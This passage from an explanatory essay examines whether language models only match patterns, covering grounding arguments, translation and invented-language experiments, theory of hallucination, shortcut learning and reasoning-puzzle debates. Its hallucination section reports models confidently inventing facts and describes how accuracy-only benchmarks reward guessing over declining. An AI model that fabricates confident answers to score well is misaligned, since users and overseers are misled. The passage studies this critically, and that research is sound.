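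The limit for human text in the same study is almost the same, 9.2 tokens. Claim (a) is therefore true of language models in roughly the same sense as it is of people. However, the models reuse long runs somewhat more often than people do, and they can recite licences, famous books and other passages repeated in their training text. A critic could still argue that large models borrow more of their content than their wording shows, but that can't be true of everything they write, since they have proved theorems that nobody had proved before.

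Copying could explain why the words within a seven-word piece fit together. But even if each piece were ten tokens long, a 500-token page would have 49 joins, and the training text may never have contained the sequence of words across each join.

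## Can meaning be learned from words alone?

When people write, they get from one phrase to the next by having something to say. According to claim (c), a language model has nothing to say, because the process that produces its text doesn't involve meaning. The main argument for this claim is that a model trained only on text never encounters the things the text is about.

### The octopus and the coconut

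Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made this argument in their 2020 paper. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, or what people use the expressions to get across. For example, someone might say "It's cold in here" to get another person to close a window. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it, and intents concern things outside language, such as windows. The training text contains only the expressions, so Bender and Koller conclude that a system can't learn the relation from it.

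Their octopus lives between two desert islands. An English speaker is stranded on each island, and the two send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. The octopus is extremely intelligent but knows no English. It taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers each castaway in the other's place. It may use the word "coconut" correctly, but if someone showed it a coconut and a mango, it couldn't tell which was the coconut.

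*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) compares this with an argument that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad published in 1990. Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each definition consists of more Chinese characters, and looking those up leads only to more definitions in Chinese. The symbols lack grounding, a link to the things outside language that they are about.

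Bender and Koller also expected the octopus to be exposed if a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult or fight off a bear with a few sticks, because it would have no useful answer. When they tested GPT-2, it couldn't complete "Three plus five equals", and they argued that no model trained purely to predict text could do this sum.

These predictions were wrong. GPT-3, which OpenAI released the same year and trained only on text, could already do such sums. By 2023, as Coelho Mollo and Millière note, models often gave plausible replies to questions like the one about the catapult. Those replies are weaker evidence against Bender and Koller, because their octopus had read only two people's messages, while the web has plenty of advice about catapults and bears. But their prediction about sums was about language models, and it failed because text contains more usable information than they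 allowed for.

Their argument does not depend on the predictions. In the version that Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss, the castaways may never notice the octopus, and its messages still seem to have meaning only for the people reading them. No test of ability could refute this version, because it would apply even if the octopus passed them all.

In the list of questions and answers published in May 2026, Bender conceded that models trained on images as well as text meet the 2020 definition in a thin way. Most of the leading assistants now take images, so the argument about text alone no longer fully applies to them, even by Bender's account. But linking the word "coconut" to pictures of coconuts is still far from knowing what a castaway wants with one.

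### Meaning as a place among other concepts

The octopus argument depends on the assumption that a word can't mean anything to a system without access to what the word refers to. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject this assumption in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. The word "justice" has a meaning even though there is nothing to point at, and people can explain why a perpetual motion machine wouldn't work even though nobody has ever seen one.

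Piantadosi and Hill's best example is "postage stamp", a term for something you can point at. Most stamps are small pieces of printed paper, but one could imagine stamps that are made of glass, are larger than a house, or exist only online. You would still pay for them and attach them to a letter so that someone would deliver it. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the meaning of "postage stamp" comes mainly from its relations to concepts such as payment, letter and delivery. Philosophers call these relations the term's conceptual role. When credit cards became a new way to pay, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

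If this is right, a model could learn a good deal of meaning from text. People's concepts shaped what they wrote, so a learner can try to infer from the text how those concepts are related, much as one can build a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. Piantadosi and Hill cite a study in which a model trained on text recovered much of the structure of colour space, meaning which colours are similar. In another study, models needed only a few examples to connect such a structure to the things it describes. An octopus that had learned how the concepts are related might therefore learn to pick out coconuts soon after coming ashore.

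"Meaning without reference in large language models" doesn't claim that models have everything people have. It treats reference as one part of a word's role, which matters for some words and not for others. An octopus that learned English only by intercepting messages wouldn't know what a coconut looks like, but "coconut" could still mean something to it, just as "water" meant something to people before they knew that water was H₂O.

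Some philosophers reject the theory behind this reply. The theory applies most easily to logical words such as "and", which don't refer to anything, but *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) maintains that even "and" has no meaning when a language model produces it. Others accept the theory but want more evidence. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that theories of conceptual role traditionally also require sensitivity to how concepts combine and what follows from them. Similar vectors don't establish this sensitivity. The vectors for "hot" and "cold" are similar, but someone who knows the words knows that a cup of tea can't be both at once. A better test is whether a model draws the right conclusions from what it reads.

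### Borrowing a reference

Another reply accepts that words need to refer to things but denies that the speaker needs any contact with those things. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) describes a student, Luke, who has read one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly stated that he proved arithmetic incomplete. Luke repeats the claim in a text message. The paper also describes ants at a picnic that happen to walk through the sand in a pattern that looks like the same sentence.

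The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about Peano. Luke's only substantive belief about Peano is true of Kurt Gödel instead, so his beliefs can't connect the name to Peano. Externalists, such as the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, explain the connection by the word's history. Luke got "Peano" from a community of speakers whose use of it goes back to Peano himself. In the same way, people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm".

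A model's training text has the same kind of history. On this view, the text consists of words that people have already used to refer to things, whereas Bender and Koller regard it as bare form. The connection between those words and things holds whether or not the model has access to it. Whether the model's own words refer depends on whether it belongs to the community of speakers, which Mandelkern and Linzen leave open. Belonging may require at least an implicit intention to use words as others do. Luke has this intention and ants do not, but it is hard to say whether a language model has it.

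Even if the reply succeeds and the model's words refer to things, that wouldn't explain why its sentences make sense, because a word can refer without fitting the words around it. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider a model that picks single words from a corpus at random. They argue that each word keeps its meaning, because it was copied from a meaningful use, but that the sentences the model forms have none. Shannon's sample beginning "representing and speedily is an good apt" is text of this kind.

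### Five kinds of grounding

People who argue about whether models have grounding often mean different things by it. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects the word "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Stored sights, sounds and movements |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation takes it to mean |
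| Epistemic | Facts about dogs in a store of knowledge |

Language models have relational grounding, the kind Piantadosi and Hill emphasize. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that only referential grounding would answer the octopus argument. They also note that sensory grounding only connects one representation to another. Inside a computer, a picture of a dog and the word "dog" are both lists of numbers, and something still has to connect the picture's list to actual dogs. They conclude that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding, which makes Bender's concession about images seem less important.

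They think a model needs the right causal history, and they argue that training on human feedback can provide it. For example, if raters mark down answers that put the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the tower's actual location affects the model's weights through the raters. A 2025 blog post, *LLMs are not just statistical pattern matchers*, makes a similar argument about training with rewards, although it agrees with Bender and Koller that models still lack grounding in fundamental ways compared with people.

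### What a learner can recover from text

Whether text contains enough information to recover meaning is partly a mathematical question. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied it in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, using artificial languages where the meaning of an expression is its value, so "2+6" means 8. The learner never sees a value and can only check whether two expressions are equal in a given context. The result of each check is always correct. Programmers write similar checks into their code, and ordinary sentences such as "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" can give the same kind of information.

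This is enough for a language of sums. To represent "2+6", the learner tests all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, until it finds one that equals "2+6". That string is "8". The same search for "5+3" also ends at "8", which shows that the two sums mean the same. The learner can find which expressions are equal in this way, but not what eight is. Merrill and colleagues proved that the method works for any language in which an expression has the same value wherever it can occur.

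In most languages, the meaning of an expression can depend on where it appears. In a computer program, for example, x may be 3 in one place and 7 in another. Merrill and colleagues constructed a set of simple programs for which the learner must fail. Each program contains a number n and tests whether n is less than M, a secret number that is the same in every program and may be infinite. Suppose the learner has asked about every n up to 1,000, and each time n was less than M. Then M could be infinite or 1,001, and the answers would differ only from n = 1,001 onwards. However many questions the learner asks, some finite M will fit the answers as well as an infinite one.

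This is Goodman's problem again, and it isn't specific to learning from words. A learner that could run the programs would get exactly the same answers and still not know M. The theorem also sets perfection as the standard for success. If n could never exceed a million, a learner could find M with about 20 well-chosen questions, each halving the remaining range.

The value of an English expression can change with its context. Pronouns change what they refer to, and *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) gives a proof based on subtler cases. For example, "the morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but someone can believe that the morning star is a planet without believing that the evening star is one. Merrill and colleagues think their negative result probably extends to natural language, but they haven't proved this. Even if it does, it rules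 out only perfect recovery of meaning from text, and people also misunderstand each other. Experiments are needed to find out how much meaning a model can recover in practice.

### Translating nonsense

In 1903 a schoolmaster named Andrew Ingraham made up the sentence "The gostak distims the doshes." Nobody can point to a dosh, but an English speaker can tell that doshes are countable and that distimming them is something a gostak does. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, tested how well language models can use clues like these. They replaced most of the content words in a passage, such as nouns and verbs, with random pronounceable strings. They kept the word order, small words such as "the" and "if", and endings such as "-ing", and asked a model to translate the result into English.

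One passage, about US federal law, came from a published paper, so a model might have recognized it. Others were too new for that. Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a nonsense version of a sports article about a football trade on the day the article appeared. The model correctly translated "in which he dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs" as "in which he had 88 receptions for 884 yards". It also recovered the team's offer to the player of a one-year deal for $12 million. But it named the wrong teams and turned the writer's complaint about years of mediocrity into praise for "steady growth".

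No text about football contains "plonges", so the model can't have learned what usually follows it. A method that looked only at the last few words would have continued the English translation while ignoring the nonsense it was supposed to translate. The model had to use weak clues spread over the whole passage. If a nonsense noun could stand for any of 10,000 nouns and each clue fits one noun in ten, one clue leaves 1,000 candidates and four independent clues leave one.

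A transformer adds up scores, which suits this kind of problem. If a clue makes a word ten times as likely relative to its rivals, it adds about 2.3 to the difference in their scores. Four such clues add about 9.2, which makes the word 10,000 times as likely. Real clues overlap, so they narrow the options less than this. But each word the model works out becomes a clue to the others. The numbers 88 and 884 suggest football statistics, football suggests that the capitalized nonsense words are teams and players, and a team that gives a player one year of something for $12 is probably offering a contract.

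The clues can also lead to the wrong answer. Another passage came from a Reddit post only a few days old, whose writer had bought *ontbijtspek*, a Dutch breakfast bacon, tasted it, and then wondered whether it was safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 translated the nonsense version as a question from someone who had found MSG in a Chinese grocery in the United States. The translation correctly described someone who tasted a product, read the label, got worried and found conflicting advice, but almost every other detail was wrong.

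Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas then changed a single word, replacing the made-up name "Splud" with "Netherlands". The model wrote about *rookvlees*, a smoked beef that the writer had found among the sandwich meats in a supermarket. The change also corrected words elsewhere in the text. The original writer had looked for an answer in both English and Dutch, which the first translation had turned into Google and Wikipedia. With "Netherlands" in the text, two languages fit better, and the model got both right. It still had the wrong meat, but naming the country was enough to change the meaning of most of the other words.

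These are demonstrations rather than a systematic test. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas describe a few passages in detail and promise full results later. They also plot a rough similarity score for translations of 150 passages of fiction, podcasts and scripts, but a high score shows only that two texts are about similar things. A phrase about steady growth and one about years of mediocrity could easily score as similar. They believe models are better at these translations than people, but they give no scores for people.

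Cybernetic Forests' *Unreasonable Effectiveness*, a critical reply, argues that the meaning comes from the prompt, which a person wrote, and that the model only transforms it. The structure of the nonsense passages did come from people, but the prompt didn't include the fact that Dutch supermarkets sell smoked beef for sandwiches. The model learned that in training and used it where it fit. The critic could answer that people wrote the training text too. That is true, and it is also why Piantadosi and Hill expect a model to learn something about meaning from the text.

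Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas accept that the models are matching patterns, but they object to the word "merely". They think people do much the same when they read a blurred word by looking at the words around it.

### Following the rules of an invented language

The nonsense passages were still based on English, so the patterns the model had already learned helped it. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tried to design tasks in which the instructions conflicted with learned patterns. They described invented languages to several models without giving any examples of correct output. Each model did each task 50 times.

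One task tested whether a model uses letter pairs that are very rare in English, such as "qw", just because they appear in its prompt. The first prompt asked for a story in ordinary English. The second made the same request but also listed the rare pairs. The third described those pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. If the presence of the pairs were enough to make a model use them, the second and third prompts should have produced similar results.

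The hardest task was a translation with about 17 rules, in which the correct answer consisted mainly of numbers and punctuation marks and shared no characters with the prompt. The table gives each model's median results. For the stories, it shows the share of rare letter pairs, and for the translation, similarity to the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Ordinary story | Pairs listed, English requested | Pairs as a new language | Hardest translation |
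|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 57% | 0.06 |
| Qwen, reasoning in writing first | 0% | 2.1% | 63% | 0.65 |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 71% | 0 |
| Llama | 0% | 0% | 0.04% | 0 |

For the first three models, the researchers removed stray material such as comments from the stories before counting. These models used the pairs heavily when told to and very little otherwise, so the instruction mattered far more than exposure. Llama, the only base model, hardly used them, and the small difference between its last two story results could be chance.

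In another task, the models had to add an irrelevant second verb to each verb in a text. When the prompt also specified that the two verbs should be unrelated in meaning, every model chose verbs that were less similar to each other, even though verbs that occur close together in English are usually related.

An easier translation task used ordinary letters. In one of its two systems, the ending "-qw" marked the past tense and "-jx" the present. In the other, "-jx" marked the past and "-qw" the future, so copying the endings would have given the wrong tenses. All the models' translations were closer to the right answer than random strings were. That is a weak test, but Qwen's translations sometimes matched the answer exactly, which would be very unlikely if it were only following familiar letter sequences.

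The sharp drop on the hardest translation suggests that models still depend a good deal on familiar forms. GPT-4o did reasonably well with letters but failed almost completely with numbers and punctuation, although much of the logic was the same. Zimmerman and colleagues present their results as proof that models can follow such rules, not as a measure of how reliably they do. The results are also early ones from a larger project, and GPT-4o dates from 2024.

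The experiments are strong evidence against claim (b), that models choose words by surface frequency, at least for the models that had post-training. They are weaker evidence against claim (c). A model that follows a rule about the past tense is responding to the instruction's meaning in Piantadosi and Hill's sense. But nothing in the task connects the model's words to anything outside language, so Bender could accept every result.

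### Does the reader supply the coherence?

The MSG translation lends some support to the worry of Bender, Gebru and colleagues that readers supply the coherence themselves. It reads like a sensible question from a worried shopper, and a reader who saw only the translation would not suspect that the original was about bacon. Readers who find a text coherent may assume that it is also correct.

But a reader's generosity can't explain why the translation improved when the prompt included the word "Netherlands". Anyone can compare the new translation with the original post and see that both mention English and Dutch. In the invented-language tasks, a computer program compared the translations with an answer key and found exact matches without interpreting what the model meant. The correctness of a machine-checked proof doesn't depend on a reader either.

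A critic can still reply that real coherence requires someone who meant the text to fit together. By that definition, a model's essay is incoherent unless the model has intentions, however well the essay does on such checks.

### Disagreements about facts and about a word

Some of this dispute is about facts. Experiments refuted Bender and Koller's predictions about what a text-trained model could do. Researchers can investigate whether a model's concepts are related in the way that people's are by testing what it infers and examining its internal representations. Whether a text-trained model could learn to pick out coconuts after seeing only one or two is also a factual question. Whether a model has the simple intentions that Mandelkern and Linzen describe is partly factual, but people would first have to agree on what would count as evidence.

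Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on these facts. Suppose the octopus has never seen a coconut but answers every question about coconuts correctly and draws the right conclusions from the answers. Piantadosi and Hill would say that it knows much of what "coconut" means. Bender would say that it has learned how people use the word but not what it means. Both sides expect the octopus to behave the same way from then on, so no further experiment on it would decide between them.

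In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-processing researchers who answered agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The result doesn't show how many of the others expected such models to fail, and how many wouldn't have called their success understanding.

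## Which wrong connections still get through?

When a current language model makes a mistake, it usually writes something fluent and plausible, such as a false date of birth, because it gave that continuation a fairly high probability. It seldom produces senseless tokens from the tail of the distribution. The plausible mistakes have several causes, and only some of them support the pattern-matching objection.

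### Facts without a pattern

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn.

All three answers have the right form, because a model can learn from millions of sentences what a date looks like. But other people's birthdays are no evidence about Kalai's. If the training text doesn't contain his birthday, a model gets the lowest expected loss by spreading its probability evenly over all 365 days, and a date drawn from that distribution will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

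Kalai and colleagues prove a more general result by comparing writing with an easier task, telling valid texts from errors. Suppose half of a pile of texts are valid ones, drawn as they occur in the training data, and the other half are random errors. Any language model can sort the pile if we count a text as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. Then

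error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of possible valid texts. The last term, δ, compares how often the model writes texts above the cut-off with how often those texts occur in the training data, and is zero if the two rates are equal.

To prove this, suppose a share s of the errors lies above the cut-off. Each has a probability of more than 1/E, so the model writes one of them with probability at least s. Now suppose a share r of the valid texts in the pile lies below the cut-off. If δ is zero, the model also writes texts from below the cut-off with probability r. At most V of these texts are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/E, so the model writes errors from below the cut-off with probability at least r − V/E. Its total error rate is therefore at least s + r − V/E, where s + r is twice its error rate in sorting.

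For one unknown birthday, V is 1 and E is 364. A model that gives every date a probability of 1/365 puts them all below the cut-off of 1/364. It therefore sorts the false dates correctly and the true one incorrectly, which is an error rate of 50%. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 99.7% in writing, which is also the actual rate.

A model could avoid these errors by always replying "I don't know", but δ would then be large, because writers rarely write that where a date belongs. Pretraining keeps δ small, since a model with a large δ could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities. Kalai and colleagues therefore think hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. For example, a program that looked up answers in a fixed set and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

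How often a base model has to guess depends on how many facts are missing from its training text. A method that goes back to Alan Turing can be used to estimate this. If 20% of the birthday statements in the text are the only mention of a person's birthday, then removing one statement at random has a 20% chance of leaving the text without that birthday. So roughly 20% of new questions of the same kind should be about a birthday missing from the text.

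Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model's error rate on facts such as birthdays is at least about the share of those facts that appears exactly once in its training data. This bound holds even if the model remembers every birthday it has seen, because the facts that appear once are used only to estimate how many are missing from the data. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, since these all appear many times.

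Other errors occur when there is a pattern but the model can't use it. A bigram model, for example, can't make a verb agree with a distant subject. DeepSeek-V3 had a similar difficulty when Kalai and colleagues asked it how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, probably partly because its input is made up of tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and counted one, but reasoning could not have produced Kalai's birthday, which doesn't follow from any pattern.

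### Why models guess

Post-training could teach a model to decline when it would have to guess, but most tests don't reward declining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers only as right or wrong. Under that scoring, a guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has none.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, gives a real example from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but it attempted nearly every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

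They also tried a simple remedy on four leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and declined to respond if the two answers disagreed. All four made fewer errors, but their accuracy also fell because some of the discarded answers were right. A developer who cared only about accuracy would therefore reject the remedy.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer loses 3 points and a right one earns 1, a model that is right with probability p can expect p − 3(1 − p) points, which is above zero only if p is above 75%.

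This explains well why guessing has persisted. It is harder to tell how much of the guessing the tests caused. The experiment shows that accuracy scores penalize one remedy for guessing, but it doesn't show that they made the models guess.

### A circuit for unfamiliar names

Lindsey and colleagues found that the features that lead Claude 3.5 Haiku to decline to answer are active by default, and that features for familiar people and things suppress them. The model answers basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked the same about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up. When the researchers turned on the features for a known answer, the model replied that Batkin plays chess.

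The circuit can also misfire without any intervention. When the researchers asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. They attribute the error to his name being familiar enough to suppress the features for declining, although the model could not recall any of his papers. The circuit thus uses familiarity with a name as a shortcut for having an answer, which is usually but not always correct.

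The shortcut seems to come from pretraining. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando and colleagues found features for known and unknown names in the base version of Gemma 2. Changing these features in the post-trained version could make it decline questions about familiar people or invent facts about unfamiliar ones. Post-training apparently adapted this existing distinction to control when the model declines to answer.

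### Valid sentences without the right rules

The birthday problem arises because a fact is missing. A learner can also have as many examples as it wants and still not know what else is valid. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) studies this problem as a game. An opponent chooses a language, meaning any infinite set of strings, from a list that may also be infinite. It then reveals the language's strings one by one, in any order, so that every string eventually appears. The learner knows the list but not which language was chosen. After each example, it must produce a new string without being told whether that string is valid.

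Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that, for every such list, some method eventually produces only valid new strings. This is surprising because Mark Gold showed in 1967 that the learner often can't work out which language the opponent chose.

An example with numbers shows how both can be true. Suppose the list contains the set of all whole numbers, including negatives, and, for each whole number, the set of that number and all those above it. The opponent has revealed −5, 0, 3 and 40. If the learner guesses that the set starts at −5, the next number might be −6. If it guesses that the set has no lowest number, the set may start at −5. The opponent can exploit this uncertainty forever, so no method is certain to settle on the right set. But 12 and 41 are safe answers, because every set that is still possible contains all the whole numbers above −5.

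So a learner can produce entirely valid output without ever identifying the rules. The transformers that gave good taxi directions from a bad map of Manhattan are a similar case in practice. This weakens one argument against the objection, since a model that writes only grammatical sentences need not have learned the grammar that people use. But it doesn't support the claim that models choose words by surface frequency, because the learner in the example uses the possible sets to work out which numbers are safe, regardless of how often a number has appeared.

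A learner that never guesses below the lowest number it has seen may miss a large part of the set, but guessing lower risks mistakes. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare the mistakes to hallucination and the narrow coverage to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a few of the kinds of output it should. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) examines this trade-off further. Kalai and colleagues summarize such work as showing that, for many classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid strings or miss part of the valid range.

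The trade-off is milder if the learner doesn't have to cover everything. In the example, it can guess one lower number each time the opponent reveals a new lowest one. If the set has a lowest number, the opponent can do this only a finite number of times, so the mistakes eventually stop. Kleinberg and Wei (2026) report in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* that a learner can always cover half of the language, counted along a fixed ordering of its strings, and still stop making mistakes. It can't guarantee more, because the opponent also reveals one string per turn and can reveal about half of them first.

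But that half may be very unevenly spread. Kleinberg and Wei proved that, for some lists, any learner that eventually stops making mistakes must produce almost nothing from arbitrarily large regions of the language. If nearby strings have similar content, this would resemble a model that writes well in general but hardly ever on some topic. A later paper, *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026), shows that when strings have positions in two or more dimensions, there may be no best method, since better coverage of one possible language can require worse coverage of another. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) shows that a learner that has to cover the language promptly can make its hallucinations rare but can't eliminate them.

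These theorems assume a hostile opponent and a learner that has unlimited computing power but never gets feedback. People don't write to mislead a learner, and post-training does give feedback, so the theorems can't predict how often an actual model will be wrong.

### When sentence structure stands in for the subject

A model answers "France" when asked "Where is Paris located?" In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) also got "France" in reply to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsensical question with the same kinds of words in the same order. The close link between Paris and France could explain this by itself, so they designed an experiment to test whether sentence structure also matters.

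They trained OLMo-2, an open family of models, further on 21,606 examples that linked pairs such as a place and its country or a work and its genre. The wording was deliberately vague, so it didn't give away the relation. But each relation had a sentence structure of its own. For example, a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country, while a work, after an aside between dashes, "evidently shares an established relationship with" its genre. The researchers then tested whether the model could still complete a pair in a sentence with the structure of a different relation. The table gives the accuracy of the version with 13 billion parameters:

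| Wording of the test sentence | Structure from the pair's own subject area | Structure from another area |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Words with opposite meanings | 93% | 56% |
| Random words of the same kinds | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a new structure | 84% | 50% |

Although the sentences about countries and genres mean much the same, swapping their structures cut the model's accuracy by more than half. Replacing words with their opposites barely reduced it. Changing the structure also lowered accuracy from 93% to 42% in the version with 1 billion parameters, and from 92% to 51% in the version with 7 billion. The models had learned to use a cue unrelated to the sentences' meaning.

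The models used more than this cue, since accuracy fell to 13% when random words filled the familiar structure of nouns and verbs. When a paraphrase changed the structure but stayed within the subject area, the largest model still got 84% right, compared with 53% for the smallest. The researchers had also built the training data so that structure always went with subject area. The experiment shows that a model will learn such a shortcut when it works every time, which fits the general preference for simple rules. It doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary text.

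Shaib and colleagues also looked for the shortcut in finished models, using prompts that ask whether a tweet is positive or negative. When they replaced words with synonyms, OLMo-2-7B got 85% right with prompts from the same area and 48% with prompts from another. GPT-4o got 69% and 36%. But they counted a prompt as from the same area if the model had already answered correctly with its exact wording, and as from another area if it had not. This method would produce some of the gap even without the shortcut, because a prompt that has just worked is likely to work again with slightly different words. The researchers call the GPT-4o results speculative because they don't know what the model was trained on. They did not test reasoning models.

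### Likely answers are easier

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "hello" becomes "uryyb". *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) found that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely string of words but only 13% when it was an unlikely one, even though the letters completely determine the answer. The paper's explanation is that a system trained to predict text will be biased towards likely text even when the task calls for something else.

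In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests with o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It also did better with likely than unlikely text when turning sentences back from Pig Latin and reversing lists of words.

The earlier models had also done much worse on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. Most of these gaps disappeared with o1-preview. It formed 100% of the ordinary acronyms correctly and 99.9% of the rare ones, though it used far more tokens on the rare ones. A gap reappeared on harder tasks. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse.

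A preference for likely text often helps, as when someone who can't read one letter in a handwritten note chooses the letter that makes a normal word. In deciphering, the same preference causes errors when the message is unusual and the model hasn't decoded every letter reliably. Judging by the scores, probability affects the answer, but so does something else. A system that relied only on how likely the message was would get almost none of the unlikely ones right, whereas o1-preview decoded 47% of them correctly.

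Small current models still have preferences of this kind. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random strings of letters and examined which shift each model attributed each string to. A random string gives no evidence for any of the 26 possible shifts over the others, but every model clearly favoured some. The preferences differed between models, so they can't simply reflect how common each shift is in the world's text.

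### Irrelevant kiwis

School mathematics problems contain another misleading cue, since nearly every number in them is needed for the answer. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple changed the names and numbers in 100 problems from a popular test, and also added clauses that didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and gave 185. Clauses like this cut accuracy by up to 65%.

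This is good evidence of a shortcut, because "but five of them" usually introduces something to subtract. The evidence from changing only names and numbers is weaker. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeats that part of the study with 15 versions of older open models. The median drop on the changed problems was 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.5 in the original results for the same models. With only 100 original problems, a model that gets 80% right has a standard error of about 4 points, so a typical drop could be chance for any one model. But all 15 did worse, which suggests a real effect. The models may have memorized some of the original problems, which are on the web, or the new ones may be slightly harder.

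*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tests newer models on the same 100 problems. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, still collapsed when the problems contained irrelevant sentences or came with a lot of extra text. The reasoning model o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, did not collapse when the problems contained irrelevant sentences. The stronger models also handled most changes of format and wording. The prompts differed from those in the original study, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but this kind of distraction is evidently not a permanent weakness of models trained on text.

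### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, some of the same Apple researchers drew a broader conclusion in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues). They tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on four puzzles that can be scaled to any size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Moving n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 127 for 7 discs and 1,023 for 10.

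In every puzzle, accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. As the models approached that size, they began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in that puzzle but no more than about five in a river-crossing puzzle with a much shorter solution. The researchers suggested that the larger river-crossing puzzles might be rare on the web, which would mean the models depended on familiar examples.

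The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which Alex Lawsen wrote with the model Claude Opus. Lawsen later described it as a joke and acknowledged mistakes in it, but some of its objections were sound. The river-crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs of people if the boat holds only three, and the Apple team had counted answers to such puzzles as failures. Another objection was that the models had to write out every move, which takes a lot of text for a large tower. When Lawsen instead asked for a program that prints the moves, models did well on a tower of 15 discs.

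A sudden collapse doesn't require a failure of reasoning, either. If a model has a 0.5% chance of getting each move wrong, independently of the others, it has a 53% chance of solving 7 discs without a mistake and a 0.6% chance of solving 10. A person writing out the 1,023 moves for 10 discs would probably make a mistake too. But occasional errors can't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder, or why Claude failed so early in the river crossing.

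*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) settled part of the dispute. When tested only on solvable river-crossing puzzles, models solved some with more than 100 pairs. Puzzles of that size are solvable only if the boat holds at least four people, and they are then quite easy because two pairs can repeatedly cross and send one pair back with the boat. The Tower of Hanoi remained difficult. Models began to fail at around eight discs even when they could work in smaller stages, so the length of the answer wasn't the only problem.

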